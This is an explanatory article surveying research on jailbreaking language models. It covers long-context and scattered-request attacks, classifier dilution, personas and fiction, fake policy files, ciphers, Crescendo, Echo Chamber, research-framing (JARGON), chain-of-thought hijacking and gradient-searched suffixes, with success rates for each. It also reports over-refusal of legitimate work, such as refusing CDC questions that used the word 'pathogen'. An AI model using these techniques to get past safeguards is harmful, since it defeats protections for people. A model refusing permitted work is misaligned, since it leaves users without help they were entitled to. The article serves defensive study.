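*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) contains the most direct test of weakening instructions. The test gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, either a short system prompt telling it to refuse dangerous requests or a 4,896-word summary of the document Anthropic uses to describe how Claude should behave. Both prompts helped when they were right next to the attack. On one pair of jailbreak templates, the model resisted 44.0% of attacks without a system prompt, 64.5% with the short one and 87.2% with the long one.

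The researchers then put up to 65,536 tokens of text from *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between the system prompt and the attack. The system prompt helped less as the padding grew, and eventually the model resisted fewer attacks with a system prompt than without one, given the same padding.

Lowet and Kurzeja had predicted the shrinking benefit from earlier work showing that attention to a system prompt decays over a long dialogue. But lost attention doesn't explain why the system prompt ended up doing harm. If the prompt had only lost its effect, the results with and without it should have converged. Something else must have contributed, and the experiment doesn't identify it.

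Padding had a less consistent effect on the model without a system prompt. In this test, the model resisted 44.8% of attacks with no padding, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens of padding, 50.6% with 16,384, 45.9% with 32,768 and 35.9% with 65,536. Moderate padding made the model slightly safer, and only the longest padding made it clearly less safe.

Two kinds of defence remained effective at every context length. One was a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activations that makes refusal more likely. The other was the researchers' own constitutional adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on examples of principled behaviour. Both act on the model at every token, so padding can't move them further away. This supports the idea that system prompts weakened because of their distance. However, the adapters made the model refuse more harmless requests and perform worse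 at coding and using tools.

The evidence comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and one pair of attack templates. The researchers left out their other three attacks because padding greatly changed how often those attacks succeeded, even without a defence. A much larger model may follow distant instructions better, but this experiment didn't test one.

### Requests the model has to infer

In all these tests, the harmful request appears somewhere in plain words. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) instead split each request into two to four fragments, none of which states the whole aim, and scattered them through the text of old books. A neutral question at the end asks the model to bring the information together. The model has to infer the aim from the fragments before it can refuse.

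The study tested 100 harmful requests on 15 models, with no filler, 16,000 tokens or 64,000 tokens of filler. The researchers inserted each request both whole and in scattered pieces, so the effects of scattering and length can be measured separately. An attack counted as a success only if a judge model gave the answer the top score of five. The table shows success rates for some of the models, with the rates for scattered requests averaged over three ways of splitting them.

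| Model | Whole: no filler | Whole: 16,000 | Whole: 64,000 | Scattered: no filler | Scattered: 16,000 | Scattered: 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 29% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 40% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 42% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 28% | 45% | 73% | 95% | 94% |
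| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% | 36% | 40% |
| Average of all 15 | 0% | 4% | 5% | 45% | 57% | 58% |

On average, 64,000 tokens of filler raised the success rate by only five points when the request was whole. Scattering the request raised it by 45 points, even without filler. Having to infer the request therefore weakened safeguards much more than length did. Filler also had a larger effect on scattered requests, adding 13 points, nearly all of them in the first 16,000 tokens.

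The models varied widely around these averages. Gemini 3 Flash got much worse as the context grew, even when the request was stated openly. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, resisted scattered requests well until the researchers added filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, and Qwen3-Next became safer.

A model might give fewer harmful answers because it failed to find the pieces of the request. To check, Fu and colleagues scattered harmless requests in the same way. GPT-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, pieced these together 95–100% of the time, even at 64,000 tokens, so it was evidently able to find and combine the pieces at that length. At the same length, it gave a harmful answer to 60% of the harmful requests that took the most inference to piece together.

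The attack succeeded less often when the model reasoned more. At 64,000 tokens, it worked on GPT-oss-120b 88% of the time at low reasoning effort, 60% at medium and 37% at high. The researchers also read the smaller model's reasoning at 16,000 tokens. At low effort, in 73% of cases it combined the fragments without recognising that the result was harmful. At high effort this fell to 13%, but in another 10% of cases the model gave a warning and complied anyway. A provider that limits reasoning to save money may therefore also weaken a safeguard.

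One method of extra safety training cut the rate of harmful answers to scattered requests from 66% to 18% on a 7-billion-parameter model, but it raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless questions from 1.6% to 41.2%.

### Why classifiers miss things too

A separate safety classifier may have the same problem, even though it doesn't have to follow the conversation or be helpful, because many classifiers are themselves language models trained mostly on short text.

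Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 open classifiers on it, counting strict and loose settings separately. As the input grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful inputs the classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier, went from 66% to 15%. WildGuard went from 86% to almost zero, although this partly reflects garbled verdicts, which the researchers counted as errors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard held up best, falling from 84% to 69%. One of Nvidia's classifiers improved slightly between 4,000 and 32,000 words. The classifiers still passed harmless text about as well as before.

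The researchers then separated the effect of length from that of dilution by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the whole input. The detection rate fell by 18 points, from 85% to 68%, compared with 51 points, from 76% to 25%, when harmless text filled the space. About two-thirds of the 51-point decline therefore came from the harmful passage making up a smaller share of the input, and the rest from length itself.

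They also looked inside six of the classifiers. As the input grew 128-fold, attention to the harmful passage at the point of decision fell by a factor of three to five, and the classifiers' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" also shrank. When the researchers multiplied attention to the passage by eight in the most relevant heads, detection rose by 6.4 points. This supports the idea that reduced attention is part of the cause, but the gain was small compared with the overall decline. Showing the classifier only the harmful passage raised detection much more, from 48% to 70%.

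Their main remedy splits a long input into segments of 64 to 512 words, checks each one separately, and flags the whole input if any segment looks unsafe. Each harmful passage then makes up a large share of its segment. Averaged over six classifiers, this raised detection of many-shot attacks from 74% to 100%, and of NINJA attacks from 65% to 81%. A second method leaves the input whole and sharpens the attention of the heads that are best at finding harmful passages. It helped about half as much overall but added little computation.

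Splitting a text raises the risk of false alarms because each extra segment is another chance for one. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless segments and its mistakes are independent, a harmless 32,000-word document split into 128 segments of 250 words has a 47% chance (1 − 0.995^128) of at least one false alarm. Splitting also can't remove false alarms, because the system keeps any warning from its first check of the whole text. In the tests that included harmless text, most classifiers still showed a net improvement, but PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, gained nothing on average.

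A segment-by-segment check also doesn't account for how the segments fit together. It is therefore likely to miss a request scattered in fragments, and none of the five test sets that Chen and colleagues used contains one. To catch such a request, a provider would also need to check the whole conversation or the model's answer. Their results also concern classifiers that anyone can download. Anthropic's and OpenAI's production systems work differently and may handle long inputs better.

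### Long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged the third mechanism in its own product. In August 2025, it said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its example was a user who talks about suicide. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. Such a user is not trying to jailbreak the model, and the safeguards will probably fail more often against someone who is.

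In September 2025, OpenAI said it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. In October it estimated that its updated GPT-5 model remained more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about mental health and similar subjects. That estimate doesn't measure how well the model would resist someone using a long conversation to obtain, say, malware.

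There is little evidence on harmful tasks. In an early experiment, Shah and colleagues found that o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request came within a long series of messages and actions. They did not report rates. A long series also increases the amount of text, the distance from the instructions, and the model's own record of going along with what came before. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare real conversations with unrelated text of the same length.

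## Which other kinds of jailbreak are there, and why do they work?

Most jailbreaks don't need hundreds of examples or a full context window. Some fit in a paragraph, and several of the most effective on recent models are short conversations in which every message looks ordinary. It helps to group jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit, though real attacks usually exploit more than one.

### Personas and fiction

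The best-known jailbreak is a persona called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which ChatGPT users began sharing in December 2022. The user tells the model to play an AI without rules, then puts the question to that character. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of the jailbreak prompts users were sharing, is named after the persona.

Fiction works in a similar way. The attacker asks for a scene or story in which the harmful information appears. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian article about a Wall Street Journal investigation, mentions a user who asked for a napalm recipe as a bedtime story, supposedly like the ones their grandmother told. Inception, Time Bandit and Skeleton Key, three jailbreaks that researchers reported to providers, also rely on an invented setting or a claimed change of rules.

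Role-play jailbreaks are clear examples of competing objectives. Training rewards a model for staying in character and finishing a story, and nearly all role-play is harmless, so a provider can't simply train the model to refuse it. The model was also trained on many novels and scripts in which characters talk in ways a polite assistant wouldn't, so once the story is under way, the answer the attacker wants is a plausible continuation.

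A persona in a single prompt is now a weak attack on the best-defended models, but a persona kept up through a whole conversation works better. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Role-play was the most successful of the five multi-turn strategies they compared, with a success rate of 29.89%. The most successful single-prompt template was "Imposter AI", apparently a form of impersonation, with a success rate of 37.50%.

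Those averages are a poor guide to any particular model, because the 15 models range from very resistant to very weak. Cisco also chose some of its prompts from attacks already known to work well, so the rates are higher than an arbitrary role-play prompt would achieve.

Attackers have adapted story-based jailbreaks to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method called Chain-of-Lure that breaks a request into questions within a developing story. The model answers them in order, and together the answers supply what it would have refused to give all at once.

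### Text that looks official

Special markers separate the developer's instructions from the user's message, but a passage's appearance can still affect how much authority the model gives it.

In April 2025 the security company HiddenLayer described an attack on this weakness called Policy Puppetry. The attacker formats the prompt like a policy or configuration file, the structured text developers use to set a program's rules. The model may then follow the attacker's instructions as if the developer had written them. HiddenLayer reported that the technique worked, with small changes, on models from all the main providers. But the attack also used a fictional script and, in some cases, altered spellings, so its success doesn't show how much the file format contributed.

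Cisco's test provides the closest figures for newer models. A group of templates labelled "System Prompts" succeeded 27.69% of the time across the 15 models. The wider category of instruction manipulation succeeded 23.68% of the time, the highest rate of any mechanism that Conley and Chang list.

Policy Puppetry could count as another case of competing objectives, since the model follows instructions instead of refusing. The more specific weakness is that the model doesn't reliably track who wrote each passage. If it did, it would ignore the fake file, because a user's message should never be able to change the developer's rules, however it is formatted. Conley and Chang class manipulating instructions as direct prompt injection, which they list separately from jailbreaks.

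### Changes of form

Ciphers, rare languages and changes of tense alter how a request is written but leave its meaning mostly intact. They are the clearest cases of mismatched generalisation, in which the model can read the altered request but hasn't learned to refuse it. The Base64 attacks of 2023 are still a good example.

Requests in rare languages exploit the same gap, because a provider may have little safety training data in a language that the model can understand. A subtler method is to change the tense, asking how people used to make a weapon instead of how to make one. A human reader sees at once that the answer would serve the same practical purpose, but a model that learned to refuse mostly from present-tense requests may treat the request as a question about history.

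*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that use complex ciphers or stories against models that reason step by step, and takes the attacks' success as a sign that better reasoning can create new risks.

But better decoding also helps the defender. A classifier that can turn every input into plain English before checking it should catch many ciphers and translations. Harmful requests reworded in the past tense would still be hard to catch, because they are already in plain English and most questions about the history of weapons are harmless.

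In Cisco's test, a template called "Soft Paraphrase" succeeded 29.21% of the time, second only to "Imposter AI". So just rewording a request still works surprisingly often on at least some commercial models.

### Crescendo

Crescendo is a multi-turn attack that starts with a harmless question about a general subject and asks for slightly more each time, usually by referring to the model's last answer. In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) of Microsoft attribute the attack's success to the way earlier text changes what a model is likely to write next.

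They demonstrated this on Meta's Llama 2 70B with a scene between two friends that opened with an affectionate line. They measured the probability that a later sentence beginning with "You" would continue with a particular swear word, then added sentences in which the speaker became angry. The probability rose significantly, although the sentence to be completed still began the same way. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, and an insult is more likely to follow a quarrel than a declaration of friendship.

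In a second experiment, two questions led up to a request for a paragraph containing a swear word. The first was a general question about the history of swearing, and the second was a narrower one about the word itself. The narrower question succeeded 36.2% of the time when asked first and 99.99% of the time after the general one. The final request succeeded 99.9% of the time after both questions, but only 17.3% after the narrower question alone.

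Then they replaced "it" in the final request with the word itself. The success rate fell below 1%, even with the full lead-in.

Russinovich and Salem compare Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. That last result suggests this is at most part of the explanation, because earlier agreement alone wouldn't make such a small change of wording matter. The lead-in seems to make the wanted answer a more natural continuation and to let the user ask for it without naming it, because the objectionable word is already in the conversation. The experiment covers only one mild task, so the balance between these two effects may differ for other tasks.

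The researchers also removed the sentence that had pushed the model most strongly towards complying from a successful conversation. The success rate stayed high, which suggests that the effect builds up over the conversation and doesn't depend on one sentence.

An automated version, in which GPT-4 wrote the attacker's messages, jailbroke GPT-4 at least once on 49 of 50 harmful requests and Gemini Pro at least once on all 50. The average success rates across all attempts were 56.2% for GPT-4 and 82.6% for Gemini Pro. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded at least once on 43 of the 50 requests to GPT-4, with an average success rate of 37.0%.

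In manual tests, Crescendo sometimes got Gemini to write a harmful answer that a filter in the app then blocked. Adding reminders to behave ethically to each prompt reduced the attack's success rate on some tasks, but often failed when the attack had more turns or could go back and try a different route.

### Echo Chamber

The security company NeuralTrust announced Echo Chamber in 2025. It resembles Crescendo but relies even more on text the model itself writes. The opening message contains only hints, such as a description of someone in financial difficulty. The user then asks the model to expand on parts of its own answers, choosing the parts that lead toward a harmful aim the user never states. The user's messages therefore contain almost nothing for a classifier to flag, but a classifier that also reads the model's replies can detect where the conversation is going.

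According to SC Media's *AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context*, NeuralTrust tested three OpenAI models and two Google models. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against some of them for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, and more than 80% of the time for misinformation and self-harm. The rate was lower, at more than 40%, for illegal activity, the category closest to practical help with a crime. NeuralTrust did not respond when SC Media asked whether the technique could produce phishing messages or malware.

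The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most were small and cheap even by 2025 standards, so the results are weak evidence about the flagship models of 2026.

### How older attacks fare on newer models

The evidence for Crescendo is better. Hung and colleagues mainly study research framing, but they also tested Crescendo and several other attacks on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The table shows success rates for five of the seven models they tested.

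| Attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a model repeatedly rewrites one prompt) | 1% | 0% | 5% | 24% | 68% |
| AmpleGCG (machine-generated strings added to a prompt) | 1% | 5% | 10% | 27% | 75% |
| Crescendo | 11% | 23% | 22% | 79% | 73% |
| FITD (another gradual attack) | 24% | 48% | 54% | 96% | 95% |
| X-Teaming (several AI agents plan the conversation) | 22% | 18% | 59% | 94% | 100% |
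| JARGON (research framing) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Crescendo clearly works less well against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models than it used to, though the 2025 tests used different requests and judges. It still worked on about three-quarters of the requests to the Google and DeepSeek models. Gradual escalation helps most where a direct attack would fail, and on DeepSeek-V3.2 Crescendo did no better than a single prompt with a strange string attached.

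### Cisco's five-turn test

In July 2026, news reports described a Cisco test in which researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, The Next Web's summary of the Wall Street Journal's account, also gives attack success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models.

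Those are almost certainly not success rates for biological weapons. Cisco's May report covered 15 models from the same five companies, and its multi-turn success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30% across many kinds of harm. In most categories, each model faced only five attacks, far too few for a meaningful score on any one subject.

The five-turn result is therefore narrower than the headline suggests. Cisco obtained some information about biological weapons from three well-known systems, but The Next Web does not say what counted as success, how many attempts the researchers made or how useful the answers were. The experts who called some answers "dangerously accurate" were judging ChatGPT users' conversations, not Cisco's. The article includes no reply to Cisco from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats and co-wrote the May report, told reporters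 that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough.

The May report is more informative. It describes tests of models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, and compares single prompts with attacks that the attacker could adapt after each reply.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
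| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A low attack success rate on single prompts does not guarantee that a model will resist multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 failed nine times as often under multi-turn attack as it did on single prompts. In an earlier study of eight open-weight models, Cisco found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, reaching as high as 92.78% on Mistral Large-2.

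All three Amazon models, however, resisted conversations better than single prompts. The two halves of the test used different sets of attacks, so the difference between the columns reflects Cisco's choice of attacks as well as the number of turns.

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of strategy. Average rates for the five multi-turn strategies ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play, but within every strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

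These rates may also understate what a persistent user can achieve, because Cisco counted individual attacks and the average conversation contained 4.8 of them. Assuming conversations of average length, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's conversations with at least one failure could be anywhere from about 11%, if the failures were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, to about 54%, if each came from a different conversation.

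### Research and professional framing

Claiming to be a researcher no longer helps an attacker much. Hung and colleagues argue that safety training has taught current models to recognise such shallow claims, and that real technical material is much more persuasive.

The first tests used eight harmful questions on different subjects and three models: Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Before each question, the model read and briefly discussed the abstract of a real research paper. Answers were generally more harmful when the paper was on the same subject as the question. After a virology abstract, for example, answers to a question about virus synthesis scored between 0.78 and 0.96 for harmfulness.

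A single abstract from a paper about jailbreaking weakened safeguards across all eight subjects, often as much as a specialist paper did for its own subject. Hung and colleagues suggest that models were trained on many papers in which safety researchers discuss every kind of harm, and so associate safety research with legitimate questions about all of them.

Their full attack, JARGON, builds on this. The conversation opens with harmless discussion of a safety paper, and the attacker later presents the harmful request as part of the same academic exercise. It succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-5.2 and on all 100 requests to each of the other six models. The choice of paper made little difference. In a smaller test with 20 requests, papers about attacks, papers about defences and general surveys all produced success rates of at least 85%.

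These results come from repeated attempts as well as the framing. JARGON generates eight versions of each attack message, keeps the most harmful answer, and restarts if it fails. With the paper's usual settings, it can send up to 96 attack messages per request. When the researchers used one version at a time, success on GPT-5.2 fell from 93% to 54%, slightly below what X-Teaming achieved without a research paper. Success on Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, so the framing seems to be what matters there.

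The scores may also be somewhat inflated. The system extracts the parts of an answer relevant to the harmful goal before judging it, and the researchers acknowledge that this can make claims look worse than they did in context. The 100 requests include bomb-making, but also pornographic fiction and advice on pirating content, so a 99% average does not mean a 99% chance of getting weapons instructions.

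Attention measurements in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, help separate the effect of academic framing from that of conversation length. When a direct harmful question followed the academic discussion, the model's attention to the sensitive words remained high. It dropped substantially only when the question itself was rewritten in academic terms. Length may still contribute, since full papers led to more harmful answers than abstracts did in another test.

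The defences tested against JARGON helped only partly. Adding a safeguard model, which told the main model how to engage with the academic discussion while withholding harmful specifics, reduced JARGON's success on Qwen3-8B from 100% to 61%. Training Qwen3-8B to respond that way without the safeguard reduced it to 66%. On Llama 3 8B, the training lowered success from 83% to 74%, while the safeguard's warnings made the model refuse everything.

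### Attacks on visible reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its steps in a chain of thought, which gives it a chance to detect a harmful request but also gives attackers something new to manipulate.

In one method, H-CoT, an attacker takes reasoning that a model has shown to the user, edits it and puts it back into the prompt. Because the edited text looks like the model's own earlier thinking, the model may skip its usual safety check. According to *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, refusal rates fell from 98% to below 2% on models that included OpenAI's o1 and o3. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) had less success when they ran H-CoT themselves for *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, with success rates of 60% to 66% on three newer models and 11% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

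Their own attack places a difficult but harmless puzzle before the harmful request, without directly altering the model's reasoning. The model then spends a long time on the puzzle, often more than five minutes. A second model writes the prompt and revises it based on the target's responses. On 100 requests from HarmBench, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

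Zhao and colleagues call the proposed mechanism refusal dilution. In Qwen3-14B, they found a pattern of internal activity that tracks refusal. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then gave the model the same puzzle but stopped its reasoning at different lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. The refusal signal for harmful requests weakened as the reasoning got longer, while the signal for harmless requests barely changed.

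The loss of attention that any long text can cause explains only part of this. The researchers compared attention to the harmful request with attention to the puzzle, both of which stayed fixed in the prompt, and found that extra text reduced attention to the request proportionally more. A general loss of attention would have reduced both in the same proportion. The refusal signal also weakened more when the researchers disabled some of the attention heads involved than when they disabled randomly chosen ones.

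It is less clear that long reasoning explains the attack's success. On GPT-5-mini, the attack worked on 72% of 50 requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. The low- and high-effort results each differ from the minimal-effort result by only two requests, which could easily be chance. If the attack depended on making the model reason at length about a puzzle, it should have done much worse at minimal effort. Zhao and colleagues point out that the effort setting may not directly control the length of the reasoning. Alternatively, much of the success may come from disguising the request as a puzzle and refining the prompt until it works.

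More reasoning also often makes a model safer. In Cisco's test, turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast, and higher reasoning effort made GPT-oss-120b more resistant to requests scattered through a long text. A likely explanation is that reasoning helps when the model uses it to consider what the user wants, and the puzzle diverts that reasoning to something else.

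### Why real attacks combine families

Almost all of the attacks above belong to more than one family. Policy Puppetry used fiction and altered spelling as well as a file format. JARGON combines professional framing, gradual conversation and repeated sampling. Chain-of-thought hijacking combines a disguise, a long text and automated search. Crescendo and Echo Chamber differ mostly in how much the user says openly.

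Attackers combine techniques because different safety layers fail in different ways. Suppose a fictional framing gets past refusal training half the time, but a classifier blocks 95% of the prompts that use it. If the two layers fail independently, the attack succeeds 2.5% of the time. If the attacker also rewrites the request in a form that is harder for the classifier to detect, so that it blocks only 40% of the prompts, the success rate rises to 30%, even though refusal training still stops half of the attempts. However, each added disguise also makes the model more likely to misinterpret the task.

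Knowing which family a jailbreak belongs to therefore doesn't help a provider much in fixing it. A provider that learns of a successful "role-play attack" still has to find out which part of the prompt defeated which layer of defense.

### What the two standard causes leave out

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation explain personas and ciphers well, but they fit some of the other attacks only if we interpret them loosely. Crescendo, for instance, could count as mismatched generalisation, on the grounds that refusal training concentrates on single messages. But any successful jailbreak is, almost by definition, something the training failed to cover. Unless someone can say in advance which inputs the training covers, the explanation can fit any result, so it can't predict which attacks will work.

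Refusal dilution is a better-defined exception. The model may have learned to refuse a request, and may do so when the request appears alone, but the signal that triggers the refusal fades as other text accumulates, until it is too weak to produce a refusal.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a failure that requires no trick from an attacker. After further training on harmless subjects such as mathematics or programming, reasoning models began to reason their way into answering harmful requests, for example by assuming, unprompted, that the user had a good reason. The prompts contained no conflicting instructions, and the models could still recognise the requests as harmful, so they hadn't misunderstood an unusual input. A small amount of safety training with worked-out reasoning largely corrected the problem, which suggests that the earlier training had changed how the models responded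 to requests they recognised as harmful.

Professional framing poses a different problem because the right answer can depend on who is asking. A virologist and an attacker may send the same words, and no amount of training lets a model distinguish them by the text alone. Refusing both hinders legitimate work. According to Digi.no, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship in 2026, the model refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen".

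## How are new jailbreaks found?

Hobbyists, academics, security companies and governments publish jailbreaks for different reasons, while a criminal with a working method has good reason to keep it secret. Published jailbreaks are therefore a skewed sample of those people have found, and the finder's motive often explains what a report leaves out.

### Who looks for them

Hobbyists found the first jailbreaks. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research group, told Fortune (2023) that much of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior". She compared it to phone phreaking, the hacking of telephone systems that began in the 1950s. The word "jailbreak" comes from the practice of getting around the restrictions on iPhones and similar devices to install one's own apps.

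The best-known hobbyist goes by Pliny the Liberator and has jailbroken models including Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Phi. According to VentureBeat, the outputs included instructions for making meth, and in May 2023 Pliny started a Discord community where jailbreakers could pool their methods. Hobbyists tend to share prompts freely because comparing notes is much of the appeal, though Pliny withheld a method in July 2026. Hobbyists rarely give a success rate, and a screenshot shows only that a prompt worked once.

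Beginners can jailbreak models too. *Summon a demon and bind it*, an academic study of why and how people attack models, describes an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants. People with no training in computing or language models managed it, although participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to do better.

Academics usually publish an attack method with its measured success rate. A new attack is easier to publish if it beats older ones, so researchers have little reason to tune the older ones well before comparing them.

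*Solving the “Breaking the Prompt” DEF CON AI CTF* (Ben Simon, 2026) describes how an automated attacker made by the security company Adversa cleared all five stages of a jailbreaking contest. Security companies often have a product to sell, and the post is partly an advertisement, but it also usefully reports that the DAN persona and familiar phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" consistently failed.

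AI developers also pay outsiders to attack their models before release. Beam's developer hired Gray Swan, a security company, to test the model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade, which could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario.

Government institutes work closely with the companies whose models they attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports its findings to the developer first and may never publish the details. It held back parts of the algorithm, the code and the attack strings for *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, its automated attack on safety classifiers.

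Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, explained in a talk called *State of Jailbreaks* why these groups seem to contradict one another. On one model, his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A company can therefore truthfully report strong protection while users post screenshots of the same model producing other harmful content. Providers also differed widely, with jailbreaks taking roughly 30 minutes for one and five hours for another. Davies's team has jailbroken every model it has tested.

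Criminals are the hardest group to study. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, says much of the early material in circulation was unverified and often didn't work. Her employer, Bitsight, sells information about threats, so it has some interest in finding them. The prompts criminals share openly may also be the ones they value least.

### Public contests

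Contests give people a reason to publish jailbreaks they might otherwise keep to themselves, and they record failed attempts as well as successful ones. The first large contest drew more than 2,800 participants and 600,000 prompts, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). Contestants had to make a model abandon the developer's task and produce a target output, such as a key phrase, so the contest tested prompt injection more than requests for harmful help. Its successor, sponsored by OpenAI, was closer to jailbreaking. The organiser, Learn Prompting, offered $50,000 for a track on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive dangers and $60,000 for a second track that covers AI agents, according to its launch notice, *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*.

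Gray Swan runs the Arena, a permanent site for contests in attacking AI systems. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people used it to attack AI agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings such as shopping or handling medical records. The sponsors included UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

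Those totals imply a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, but the study reports an overall rate of 12.7%, probably because it divides by user sessions, which could each contain several attempts. The rate was 27.1% for indirect prompt injection and 5.7% when the contestant talked to the agent directly. It was 4.8% for getting prohibited content by talking to the agent, the closest category to an ordinary jailbreak.

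Gray Swan and UK AISI then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. Most models, including two that were not in the contest, failed on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. Because the attacks were chosen for their success, this result measures how well good attacks transfer between models rather than how easily someone can invent one. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, so someone who breaks the most resistant model may be able to use the same attack on several others.

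The prize pool was $171,800, or about $2.80 per success. It rewarded the number of breaks, speed and being first, which encourages people to look for quick, repeatable methods. Contestants also have permission to attack and needn't worry about losing an account.

A later Arena contest tested only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 464 participants and 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Contestants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a Gray Swan contest on 13 models because it considers human attackers a better test of how well defences will withstand real adversaries.

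In 2024, there was good evidence that people were better than automated attacks at jailbreaking defended models. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared people with six automated attacks against four defences. The people's success rate was 19 to 65 percentage points higher than that of all six attacks combined.

### Searching with gradients

The best-known automated method needs a model that the attacker can run and inspect. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 under the name Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The attacker adds a short string of tokens to a harmful request and picks a target, which is the text that the model's reply should begin with. A program then searches for the string that makes the target most likely. *Claudini* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise, the loss, as

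L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | request, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the added string, the tᵢ are the tokens of the target, and p is the probability the model gives each token after reading everything before it. If the target has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1.39. If a better string raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token string has two million possible single-token changes, too many to test at every step. The program uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the input, to estimate which replacements would help most. It tests a selection of those, keeps the best and repeats.

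Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* describes unintelligible strings of characters that can override a model's safety training when a user adds them to the end of a request.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't let users compute gradients on their models. An attacker therefore has to find a string on open models and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one. Transfer now looks weak against the best-defended models, since such strings seldom worked on recent Claude and GPT models in tests by Hung and colleagues. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) point out in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* that a provider can also catch many of these strings with a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

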